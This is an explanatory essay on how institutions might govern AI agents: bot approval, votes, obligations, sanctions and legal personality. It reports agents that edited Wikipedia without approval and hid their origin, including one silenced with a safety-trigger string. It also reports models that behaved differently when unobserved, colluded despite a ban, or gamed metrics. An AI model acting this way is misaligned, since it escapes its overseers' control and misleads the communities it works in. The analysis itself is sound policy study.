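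Approval covers only that task, and a completely new task usually requires a new request. The bot should not exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. It has its own account, with a name that makes clear it is automated, but this counts as an alternative account of the operator, who remains responsible for everything the bot does. The operator may not use the bot's account to answer complaints about the bot. Approval lapses if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years.

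Some bots have administrator powers, such as deleting pages or blocking users, and only existing administrators may run them. This prevents operators from using software to acquire rights they don't have themselves. The computing pool could easily adopt a similar rule, under which only operators with the right to exclude others could run agents with that right.

In Hohfeld's terms, an approved bot has a liberty to do its task and not much more. It has no claim to have its edits kept, since other editors can undo them, and no immunity against losing its approval. Approval gives the bot permission but has little effect on what the software can do. An unapproved bot's edit can still change an article, whereas an unauthorised vote in the system of Pitt and colleagues has no effect. Wikipedia is built to let strangers edit, so it relies on people to notice and reverse improper edits.

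An AI agent tested this arrangement in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that edited pages on AI safety and forecasting and created several articles. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, and said it took responsibility for checking its content. One editor silenced the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account. According to Gizmodo, the account was blocked for running unapproved bot scripts, and the agent acknowledged on its blog that it hadn't applied for approval.

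Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. The editor who had blocked the agent later asked there about its purpose, and the agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. Another editor tried the string again, without success. The agent then posted a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules against incivility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked an uninvolved editor to file it formally because the block prevented the agent from doing so. Editors then withdrew its access to the discussion page as well.

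The agent wrote as if it were a member with claims against other members, but under the bot policy it was an unapproved second account belonging to some person. That person was the one who could have applied for approval, given an explanation or complained. The policy was hard to apply because nobody knew for certain who the person was. The agent had given a name but might have made it up, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing editors' identities. Some editors suspected a hoax by a human.

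It was also unclear to some people whether the agent was a bot in the policy's sense, because editors had designed the rules around fast, high-volume scripts and TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace. There was a similar misunderstanding at Libera.Chat, which requires bots to get permission from the people who run a channel before joining it. Several administrators of OpenClaw and Hermes agents wrote in, apparently believing that the policy didn't apply to their software.

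Wikipedia has since narrowed what any such agent could do. A guideline adopted in March 2026 extended an earlier ban on using AI to generate new articles. As Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains, editors may still use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided the model adds no content. In *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, by the news agency AFP, Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales said that AI was not trustworthy enough to edit directly, but suggested that agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss. An agent in that role would have access and could make suggestions, but would have no right to change an article.

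Greig reported in October 2026 that bots still had to be disclosed to community editors and approved by them before editing Wikipedia. OpenAI's agents had tried to edit without disclosure or approval. In March, a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, hid its origin behind home internet connections and ignored warnings until editors blocked it. Careful admission tests do little to stop operators who never apply. The computing pool can deal with this problem better than Wikipedia because it can require an agent to log in before using any resources.

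### Membership and citizenship

It is tempting to describe the agents that an institution admits as its citizens. Both citizens and agents belong to a body with rules, and both have rights there that outsiders lack. The British sociologist T. H. Marshall, in *Citizenship and Social Class* (1950), described citizenship as a status of full membership in a community, equal for everyone who has it. The comparison breaks down at several points:

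| | Citizenship | An agent's membership |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Usually automatic at birth, otherwise by naturalisation | The operator applies, sometimes for a single task |
| Equality | One basic status for all | Different rights for different roles and records |
| Political voice | In a democracy, adult citizens can generally vote | Usually none, or only through the operator |
| Exit | The person decides, but needs another country to go to | The operator decides, and can do it in seconds |
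| Expulsion | States can rarely expel their own citizens | The institution can suspend or ban the agent |

Most of these differences have the same cause. A state's citizens need somewhere to live and didn't choose where to be born, so it would be cruel to make their membership depend on a competence test or to cancel it after two years of inactivity. An operator sends an agent into a system to do a task, so the agent's membership can reasonably depend on whether the task is worth doing and whether the agent does it well.

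An editor quoted in Wikipedia's bot policy compares bot approval to a driving licence, which is a closer comparison than citizenship. A licence does not excuse dangerous driving, and driving without one is an offence even for a good driver. The analogy slightly overstates what approval allows, because a licensed driver may go anywhere, while approval covers only one operator running one bot for one task.

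Marshall divided the rights of citizens into three groups. Civil rights include personal liberty, free speech, property, contract and access to justice. Political rights are rights to share in the exercise of power, mainly by voting or holding office. Social rights range from a minimum of economic security to a full share in the life of the society. In Marshall's account of Britain, civil rights developed mainly in the eighteenth century, political rights in the nineteenth and social rights in the twentieth.

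Agents' rights are closest to civil rights. A trading agent needs to hold a balance and make binding agreements, and its operator will want a way to contest penalties. These rights also benefit those who trade with the agent. A seller that delivers to an agent wants the agent's order to be binding, whatever the seller thinks of AI.

Social rights carry over least well. A minimum income protects a person from hunger, but an agent that gets no computing power merely stops. The pool may still have good reason to guarantee an agent a minimum, as a social right would, when people depend on its work. For example, if one operator's agents schedule ambulances, the other operators could protect patients by agreeing that those agents will get their 10 units even in an overload.

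Marshall's sequence cannot be used to predict how agents' rights will develop. British workers could use their civil rights to organise and press for political ones because they had interests of their own to advance. Being able to hold a balance does not give an agent a comparable reason to want a vote. If some agents turned out to have interests of their own, the comparison with citizens would be much stronger, and permanent membership without a say in decisions would be harder to defend.

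The case for a vote is also weaker, at least in principle, when members can easily leave. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) considers the argument that online communities will respect their members' wishes anyway if members can easily move to a competitor. It finds that this works unevenly, and its cases concern human users. How easily an agent's operator can leave depends on the market. Three operators who can rent computing power anywhere have little need of a vote in one pool, but a seller whose customers all shop through a single marketplace can leave only by giving up its business.

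### Whether agents should vote

There is a simple argument for giving agents a political voice:

1. Those whom rules bind should have a say in making them.
2. An institution's rules bind its agents.
3. So agents should have a say in making the rules.

The opening premise has worked well in human institutions. It is close to Ostrom's third principle, that most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them. Frey and colleagues, drawing on Ostrom's work, argue that participation helps an institution adapt to local conditions that a central planner would miss. They also object to designers who value participation only because it makes users more compliant, and ask why members shouldn't make the moral judgements about their own community.

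The premise is false as a universal claim, however. Tourists must obey the traffic laws of the countries they visit, and hardly anyone thinks they should vote on them. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued that nearly all adults subject to a state's laws should have a vote, but he made an exception for people only passing through. Many AI agents exist for a single task and would fall under that exception even if they were human. It is more plausible to claim only that people should have a say in rules that govern their lives for a long time and that they can't easily escape.

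In the other premise, "bind" can mean two things. Rules bind agents by directing what they do. An agent can read a rule and act on it, as the planning agents in Abdullah X's experiment did, which a car can't do with a speed limit. But rules also bind people in the sense that people bear the burden of complying. If the pool cuts the allowance from 10 units to 8, the operators and their customers lose the work, while the agent, as far as anyone knows, loses nothing that matters to it.

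The case for giving someone a say in rules rests largely on whether the rules burden them, so the argument works only if "bind" means "burden" in both premises. On that reading, the agents' claim to a vote depends on whether they have interests of their own, which is an open question, but the operators' claim does not depend on the answer.

One part of the case for letting agents take part still holds, because it doesn't depend on the agents' interests. Agents may know things that operators don't, such as which jobs stall most often or which rule is impossible to follow. This is a reason to listen to them, but a weaker reason to count their votes, especially if all 30 run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, since 30 such votes may contain little more information than one.

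#### Double counting and copies

If agents vote as their operators wish, giving agents votes gives their operators extra votes. In the earlier pool, one operator runs 20 agents and the other two run 10 each. If every agent and every operator has a vote, the large operator controls 21 votes and the others control 22 between them. The large operator can then start two more agents and win by 23 to 22. The others will presumably respond by starting more of their own, and the pool will fill with agents whose main job is to vote. In effect, operators would be buying each extra vote for the cost of running another agent.

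An agent might instead vote independently of its operator. That would avoid counting the operator twice, but few operators would join a system in which they had to pay for an agent, answer for its mistakes and follow rules it had helped to pass against their wishes.

The system of Pitt and colleagues doesn't resolve this. It prevents a member from voting twice, but its members are agents, and the model doesn't include the operators behind them. Ten copies of one agent would have ten valid votes if they had all gained membership.

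#### One vote per operator, weighted votes and advice

The simplest remedy is to give each operator one vote, however many agents it runs. An operator then gains no votes by making copies, and it can still let an agent cast its vote. Wikipedia's rules are similar, since they treat a bot as an alternative account of its operator, and the general rules forbid people to use a second account to weigh in twice on a decision. The remedy depends on telling operators apart, and a determined operator could still set up extra companies to get more votes. One vote per operator also gives a hobbyist with one agent the same vote as a firm with thousands, which the firm may not accept if it pays for most of the pool.

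Weighted votes would address the firm's complaint. Suppose three operators pay for 180, 70 and 50 of the pool's 300 units, and each has one vote per unit. The largest has 60 percent of the votes and decides everything alone. To reduce its control, the pool could weight votes by the square root of what each operator pays. The weights become about 13.4, 8.4 and 7.1, so the two smaller operators together can outvote the largest by 15.4 to 13.4.

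But the largest operator could then split into two companies that pay for 90 units each. Each gets a weight of about 9.5, and together they outvote the others by 19.0 to 15.4. With one vote per unit, splitting would have gained it nothing. Any formula that gives large operators less than their proportional share of votes creates an incentive to split, so a pool that wants to restrain its largest member must be good at detecting shell companies. If it isn't, proportional votes are safer, although the largest operator can then outvote all the smaller ones unless a decision needs more than a simple majority.

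Agents could also have an advisory role, in which they report problems and propose changes but only the operators' votes count. Frey and colleagues regard suggestion boxes and non-binding polls as superficial forms of participation. That is a reasonable criticism when the participants are people, because an owner can collect their opinions and ignore them. It is weaker for agents whose operators have a binding vote, because the people who bear the costs still make the decision. If the operators have no vote either, a suggestion box for their agents would be a poor substitute for one. The pool would also need to limit how much each operator's agents can submit, because an operator could otherwise flood the discussion with copies of an agent, just as it could flood a ballot.

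Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, give a broader reason to leave decisions with people. They argue that humans should define agents' objectives and lead the audits, so that responsibility can still be traced to someone. They also warn that each new layer of automated control leaves less room for human judgement. They are writing about society at large, where the stakes are much higher than in a dispute over a job queue.

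However, the need for speed is a reason to let agents choose how resources are allocated. Pitt and colleagues designed their system for settings such as power grids and wireless networks, where decisions are too fast, frequent and complicated for human operators to make each one. If the agents can't switch between methods such as equal rations and a queue, the system may use the wrong one for hours while the operators are asleep.

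Ostrom's distinction between levels of rules, which Pitt and colleagues also use, offers a way to divide decisions between operators and agents. Everyday rules govern who gets what, rules above them govern how the everyday rules are chosen, and the top level governs who may choose. Operators could keep control of the top level and let agents vote on everyday matters within fixed limits, with one vote per operator, shared by all its agents. In the 30-agent pool, the operators might let the agents set the common allowance anywhere from 9 to 12 units a round. If the agents chose badly and everyone kept to the result, each would still finish with at least 9 units of work instead of 10, and the operators could reverse the decision the next morning.

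## Obligations, and how they compare with contracts

Once the allowance is set, whether at 9 units or 12, every agent in the computing pool has to keep to it. An obligation is something an agent must do or refrain from doing under the institution's rules. An obligation to refrain is a prohibition, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern logic of these terms in 1951. Much of the work on rules for software agents draws on that logic, according to *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023).

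In software, obligations and prohibitions also need time limits. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) counts an obligation as met if the agent performs the act within a set interval, and a prohibition as respected if the agent never performs the act during the interval. To confirm that an agent respected a prohibition, the system has to assume that any act it did not record did not happen. An agent that used a leaked password to draw units without being logged would therefore have no violation on record.

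### Writing a rule for machines

In 1995 Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published a "grammar of institutions", which splits a rule into parts that a person or a program can check one by one. Later researchers added the object, which makes six parts:

| Part | Question | The pool's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | A working agent |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may? | must not |
| Aim | Do what? | draw more than 10 units |
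| Object | To what? | of the pool's computing power |
| Condition | When? | in any round, unless the scheduler has approved an urgent job for it, |
| Or else | What follows a violation? | or else it must hand over the same number of excess units, out of its next allowances, to the other operators' agents. |

A vague rule is easy to spot when you fill in the table. For example, "Agents should use the pool fairly" has no clear aim, no time limit and no "or else".

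It is unclear how much the "or else" matters to AI agents. In Abdullah X's experiment, a detailed written rule stopped every violation without any sanction. But in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran competing firms in a simulated market, and a written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed, but a designer who leaves out the "or else" at least risks that agents may break the rule.

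Fornara and Colombetti's format also has entries for the creditor, to whom the agent owes the duty, and the event that activates the rule. For the pool, the creditor could be the operators jointly, and the event is the start of a round. As in the electronic fish market, the designer writes the rule for roles. When a round starts, the system turns the rule into 30 separate duties, one per agent, and tracks each until the round ends.

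### Commitments

Agents can also create duties among themselves. A commitment is a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor a certain result if a certain condition holds. Suppose a translation agent needs 13 units in round 5, and a weather agent has 3 to spare. The translation agent promises to return them by the end of round 8. Researchers often write this as

C(translation agent, weather agent, 3 units lent in round 5, 3 units returned by the end of round 8).

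The promise creates the commitment, but the translation agent owes nothing until the weather agent sends the 3 units. The condition is then met, and the debt becomes unconditional. If the translation agent returns the units by the end of round 8, it has fulfilled the commitment. If it has returned only 2 by then, it has violated the commitment.

The weather agent might also find in round 6 that it no longer needs the units, and release the translation agent from the debt. In Fornara and Colombetti's model only the creditor can do this, since a promise would be of little use to the creditor if the debtor could cancel it.

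A creditor can transfer a commitment more safely than a debtor can. The weather agent can usually give its claim to a mapping agent, because the translation agent still owes the same 3 units, only to a different agent. But if the translation agent could pass on its debt, it might choose an agent that never settles it. The pool should therefore require the creditor's consent to a new debtor. Contract law generally also lets creditors transfer claims freely but requires their consent to a change of debtor.

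### Duties that arise after a breach

If the translation agent hasn't returned the units by the end of round 8, it may still have to repair the damage, for example by returning 4 units by round 10. In Fornara and Colombetti's model, this second duty is part of the original commitment. The violation is "extinguished" if the debtor performs the second duty in time, and otherwise becomes "irrecoverable".

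The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic. Adapted to the loan, his puzzle has four statements:

1. The agent ought to return the units.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent returns the units, it pays no compensation.
3. If the agent doesn't return the units, it ought to pay compensation.
4. The agent doesn't return the units.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that the agent ought not to pay compensation, and the last two imply that it ought to. The arrangement itself is ordinary, and dates remove the conflict here because the duty to return the units runs until round 8 and the duty to compensate starts afterwards. A system that stores only a list of current duties, without their deadlines and history, can easily get this wrong.

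Fornara and Colombetti separate what the violator must do from what others may do about the violation. In their example, an auctioneer has to lower the asking price if nobody accepts it within a set time. If the auctioneer doesn't, it must pay a fine, and the system gains the power to announce the lower price itself and to reduce the auctioneer's reputation. Paying the fine extinguishes the violation, whether or not anyone used those powers, because the auctioneer isn't responsible for what the enforcers do.

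### Consent, interpretation and excuse

The loan resembles a contract, since one side made an offer and the other accepted it. The 10-unit rule is more like the conditions a customer accepts on joining a gym. It applies to every working agent, and no agent can negotiate it. Whatever consent exists came from the operator when it registered the agent. The operator may not have agreed to every bargain the agent makes later, so a lender needs to know the limits of the agent's authority, such as a maximum debt of 5 units. (Whether an agent could make contracts in its own name depends on its legal personality.)

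Contract interpretation is harder to carry over to agents. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood a contract to mean, while a scheduler compares numbers. An agent limited to 10 units per round could draw 10 in the last second of one round and 10 in the first second of the next, which would comply with the wording but could still overload the machines.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) raises the design question of whether an agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds problems with both. An agent that follows the text may choose the nearest harmful strategy that the text doesn't rule out. An agent that follows the purpose needs the kind of moral and social judgement that the law was supposed to make unnecessary. This is a serious problem for whole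 legal systems, where laws have many purposes that often conflict. The pool has one main purpose, to keep the load within what the machines can supply, and the operators can write that into the rule.

Contract law also excuses some failures. In the English case *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts a promoter had hired it for, and the court released both sides from the contract. The translation agent would have a similar excuse if a power cut stopped all transfers in round 8. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an excuse, which shows that the agent could not have obeyed, from a justification, which shows that it could have obeyed but had good reason not to. Operators could abuse excuses, for example by setting up an agent so that it never has enough units to repay a loan. The pool should therefore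 accept inability as an excuse only if the operator didn't cause it.

### Gaps in written rules

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the fact, long familiar to economists and lawyers, that it is routinely impossible to write a complete contract, one that fixes the consequences of every action in every circumstance. Even an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People overlook some gaps and leave others on purpose. They may leave out a term because it would cost too much to draft or because a court might be unable to verify it. They may also expect to know more later and prefer to renegotiate then or let a judge decide.

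Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals developers give to AI systems are incomplete for reasons similar to those that make contracts incomplete. They borrow the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking vases doesn't affect its reward. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes walks around the vase. The worker's contract is just as incomplete, but laws and customs fill the gap, and the worker can predict that breaking the vase will mean paying for it, losing the job or at least feeling ashamed.

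A general instruction to disturb as little as possible can't replace those laws and customs. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, the vase hardly matters, unless it is sacred to those patients. Current language models can draw on far more information about human customs than the robots of 2018 could, so the plain vase is probably an easy case now. Gaps remain difficult in an open system because the agents serve different operators, and each agent may sincerely conclude that common sense favours its own operator.

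Formal rules have gaps too. Charpenay and colleagues wrote one for hospitals that compete for donated organs. Under this rule, a hospital that has received an offer must never accept a worse match for the same request. If it does, the institution gains the power to withdraw the hospital's certificate. The rule is meant to stop unfair allocation, but as written, a hospital would also violate it by accepting the second-best organ after the best one had spoiled on the way. Charpenay and colleagues intended the rule only as a simple illustration, and an exception for spoiled organs would be easy to add, but other gaps might be harder to foresee.

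Rules that people wrote for each other can also fail for AI systems because, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful at the speed or scale of AI. The pool's original rule of 10 units per agent had this flaw, since it relied on operators not starting new agents in seconds.

More detail doesn't always help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend too little time teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, if the pool gave priority to agents that complete the most jobs, agents might split each job into ten to raise their count.

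Somebody therefore needs the authority to decide the cases that the rules leave open. In the economic models, that authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. In the pool, that could be the largest operator, which would then judge its own disputes with rivals. A scheduler with no jobs of its own is a safer choice, even if it knows less about the work.

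### Compensation and deterrence

When someone breaks a contract, courts usually award damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. A penalty is set higher than the loss to deter breaches.

If one agent draws 20 units while the other 29 keep to 10 each, it gains 9.5 units of work. Its operator's other nine agents lose 4.5 in total, so the operator gains 5 overall. The other two operators lose 10 in total. The pool's rule requires the agent to hand over its 10 excess units, which exactly covers their loss.

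If the pool catches every violation, this compensation also deters overdrawing, because the operator ends up 5 units worse off. If it catches only one in four, the operator gains 5 units per violation and loses an average of 2.5, so overdrawing is profitable. To remove the profit, the pool would have to take 20 units for each violation it catches, 10 as compensation and 10 as a penalty.

Common-law courts are wary of penalties in private contracts. English courts won't enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. States, by contrast, can impose fines. An institution for agents is like a state in that its rules apply to everyone inside, but its authority over operators may rest on a contract. A pool that sets very steep penalties might therefore be unable to collect them through a court. It doesn't need a court when the debtor still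 has an allowance, because the scheduler can deduct the units.

If compensation is the only sanction, an operator can also break a rule whenever it is willing to pay for the damage. This may be fine if the only harm to the pool is lost work, since an operator with an exceptionally valuable job can overdraw, pay for the damage and leave nobody worse off. It doesn't work for rules against stealing data or falsifying records, which an institution wants agents to obey however much their operators can pay.

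### Whether an agent can owe duties without having rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents. At least for high-stakes uses such as government, developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent that would commit crimes on command an "AI henchman".

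O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent a "legal actor". The law would attribute actions to it and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it any rights. They point out that the law already separates rights from duties, since young children have many rights but few duties. They acknowledge that the law of slavery is a disturbing precedent for duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. To the objection that AI systems are only tools, they reply that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

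In Hohfeld's analysis, the counterpart of a duty is a claim that somebody else holds, so the translation agent can owe 3 units without having any claim of its own. Hernandez Delgado adds that Spanish and British law already impose duties on certain funds that are not legal persons but have separate assets and can face claims or sanctions. These funds are a weaker precedent for AI agents than they seem, because human managers run them and decide whether to obey.

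Many laws also depend on intent, which some people deny that software can have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts could infer intent from an agent's instructions, behaviour and written reasoning, though they note that the reasoning may not be accurate. They add that intent doesn't matter for many purposes. For example, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with a law against doing so deliberately.

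The most serious objection is that the threat of punishment may not motivate some AI systems to meet their obligations. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system would already expect its owner to shut it down or reprogram it as soon as possible, so threatening it with punishment would add little. In a shorter version, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), they write that without rights "AIs have nothing to lose". They would therefore give these systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. The systems could then gain from peaceful trade, and legal sanctions could threaten those gains.

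This is a strong objection to relying on threats, but O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on designing agents to obey. An agent that keeps to 10 units because its developers built it to follow the rules doesn't need to be threatened. The dispute is therefore largely about whether developers can build such agents reliably. Hernandez Delgado doubts it, citing experiments in which models appeared to comply during tests and behaved differently when they believed nobody was checking. If the design fails, the agent has no built-in reason to obey, and on Salib and Goldstein's account, threats don't give it one.

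The need for some rights is clearer when an agent has a duty to repair damage. An agent that owns nothing can refrain from overdrawing, but it can't repay anyone. In the pool, an agent can repay with its claim to future units. This claim is a modest participation right, far short of the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. The institution can also withhold it, though the loss may not matter to the agent.

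Some participants at the Institute for Law & AI's 2025 workshop objected that a fair decision on whether an agent broke a duty might require giving the agent rights such as counsel or appeal. The proceedings, published by Lawfare, say this "seems correct" but add that agents might still need far fewer rights than most legal persons. If an agent has a known operator, the operator could exercise these rights on its behalf.

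### When breaking a rule is justified

Perhaps even a well-designed agent shouldn't always obey every rule. The Lawfare report notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and suggests that perfect obedience is probably the wrong standard for many laws. Legislators may have written some of them assuming that officials would enforce them only occasionally.

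Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as an intentional violation, and distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the violator offers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to arrive sooner | No justification, and it would rather go unnoticed | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | A justification | No sanction, but the rule stays |
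| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breastfeeding to change a platform's policy | A public explanation of why the rule is wrong | Sanction, and a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Nothing | Sanction, and no influence on reform |

When an agent claims an exception, the institution checks whether the justification is relevant, fits the agent's account of events and is consistent with reliable evidence. It also checks whether its policy allows a waiver. If the claim passes, the institution records that the agent broke the rule and waives the sanction. Recording the violation is better than pretending it didn't occur, because a long list of waivers can show that the rule needs changing. If the claim fails, the institution usually treats the case as direct disobedience. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested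 this conceptual scheme on working agents.

#### An operator's order against the pool's rule

Suppose the operator whose agents schedule ambulances orders one of them to draw 25 units at once, because a flood has tripled emergency calls. All 30 agents are already drawing 10 units, and the scheduler, which could approve an urgent job, has crashed.

The order alone can't justify breaking the rule. If it could, any operator could exempt its agents from any rule by telling them to ignore it. The principle of loyalty within limits, which underlies Law-Following AI, is useful here, although the pool's rule is not a law. The agent needs a reason the other operators could also accept, and the flood may be one.

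The agent should first look for a permitted way to get the units. It could ask other agents to lend it 15, or take over units from its operator's less urgent jobs. If either would work in time, the emergency doesn't justify overdrawing.

If neither would, the agent has to compare its remaining options. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a method from the philosopher Chris Tucker that compares options in pairs. Option *A* is acceptable against option *B* if

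the weight of the reasons for *A* over *B* ≥ the weight of the reasons against *A* given that *B* is available.

Suppose the danger to patients has a weight of 6, the other agents' lost work 2, and the damage to confidence in the rule 2. Overdrawing openly is then acceptable as an alternative to staying at 10 units, because 6 is more than 4. If the calls were routine and the danger had a weight of 3, overdrawing openly would not be acceptable. Overdrawing in secret is worse than doing it openly, because secrecy doesn't help patients and prevents the other operators from delaying their own jobs to reduce the overload.

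The method makes the reasoning explicit but doesn't supply the weights, so an operator could build an agent that gives its orders a weight of 1,000. The pool should therefore judge the case on evidence, such as records of the calls and the scheduler's crash, rather than on the agent's calculation.

If the evidence supports the agent, the pool should waive any penalty, but the operator should still compensate for the damage. An American court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but the shipowner had to pay for the damage. In the pool, the other two operators lost 15 units of work because of the 15 excess units, so the agent should hand over 15 units once the flood is over.

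The operator might also have invented the flood. If the agent had no way of checking and good reason to believe the order, its mistake excuses it, and the penalty should fall on the operator, who has no excuse.

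## Whether agents should have legal personality

When the ambulance agent owes 15 units after the flood, the scheduler deducts them from its allowance. The pool can do this because the agent is a member, and the pool's rules set what members hold and owe. But suppose the overload also destroyed the records of a clinic that never joined the pool. The clinic has no use for computing units, so it will sue for money, and the court will need a legal person to hold liable.

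Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. An institution can admit an agent as a member, but only the law can grant it legal personality. Similarly, a chess club can elect a ten-year-old as treasurer, but it can't give the child the legal capacity to take out a loan. The pool's 30 agents are members but not legal persons, while a company outside the pool is still a legal person.

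The law recognises both natural persons, who are human beings, and juristic persons, such as companies, which have some of the same rights for practical reasons. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) mentions the traditional view that the idea of a juristic person goes back to Pope Innocent IV. In a commentary of 1250, he treated a monastery as a "persona ficta", which could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

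### The law in late 2026

The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract appears in Solum's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), concludes that "AI agent" describes what the technology does but is inaccurate as a legal term. He compares AI systems with the legal standard for agency in British, Australian and American law. Agency is a relationship between two persons in which one agrees to act for the other, under the other's control, and owes the other loyalty. AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't give legal assent, take on duties of loyalty, hold property or bear responsibility.

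An AI agent's bargains can be binding even if the agent is not a legal person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no human has reviewed. The parties are the people or companies that use the programs. If the translation agent borrows 3 units, a court would treat its operator as the borrower.

An AI agent can run a shop without legal personality, as long as some person or company owns the business and is responsible for it. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna sets prices, manages the stock and hires employees.

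#### States that deny AI personality

Four American states have passed laws against legal personality for AI. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho enacted the first in July 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates North Dakota's law to 2023 and Utah's to 2024. Tennessee's governor signed the fourth in April 2026, as AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports.

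Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills of this kind in twelve states since 2022. It criticises declarations about consciousness in particular, because lawmakers can't resolve a scientific and philosophical question.

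A later legislature can repeal laws that deny AI systems legal personality, so The Regulatory Review overstates the case when it objects that they close the question permanently. These laws also have little immediate effect, because courts already treat AI systems as things that people own and use.

#### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage. John Nay, who runs the firm Norm Ai, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan in July. They argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that a legal form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

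*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, sets out rules for "artificial intelligence companies", or AICs. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, either a human or an ordinary Delaware business, who would put in cash and choose an AI agent as manager. The company could sue and be sued in its own name and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The owner would generally not be liable for the company's debts.

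Under the draft, the legal person is the company, and the agent is only its manager. The owner can dissolve the company at any time, and only the owner can start a lawsuit in its name. To join the test, an owner must also swear that it can terminate the agent. The bans in the four other states might not apply to these companies, since a Tennessee court could recognise an AIC without recognising the software that runs it.

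The draft also offers a practical way to deal with intent. A court would presume that the agent intended any consequence that "an ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably have foreseen, and that it knew whatever it could derive from its training. The clinic could then sue an AIC without proving anything about its manager's mental states.

The plan is for a limited trial in which companies would apply to a state committee, test a product for up to 24 months and tell each trading partner that the test is temporary. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reports that, as of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out a conflict of interest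 in that one of the two people who wrote the plan would run the programme, and the other founded the firm that is building it.

### Personality as a bundle of rights and duties

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a status that communities confer rather than a fact that science could discover. They also hold that the rights and duties in this status can be separated from one another. If both premises are right, lawmakers can give an AI agent only the rights and duties that solve a particular problem.

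They are most concerned about agents without owners. An agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed somebody, there would be no person to sue.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in shipping law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The injured party can therefore sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest it in port. If the owner doesn't settle the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

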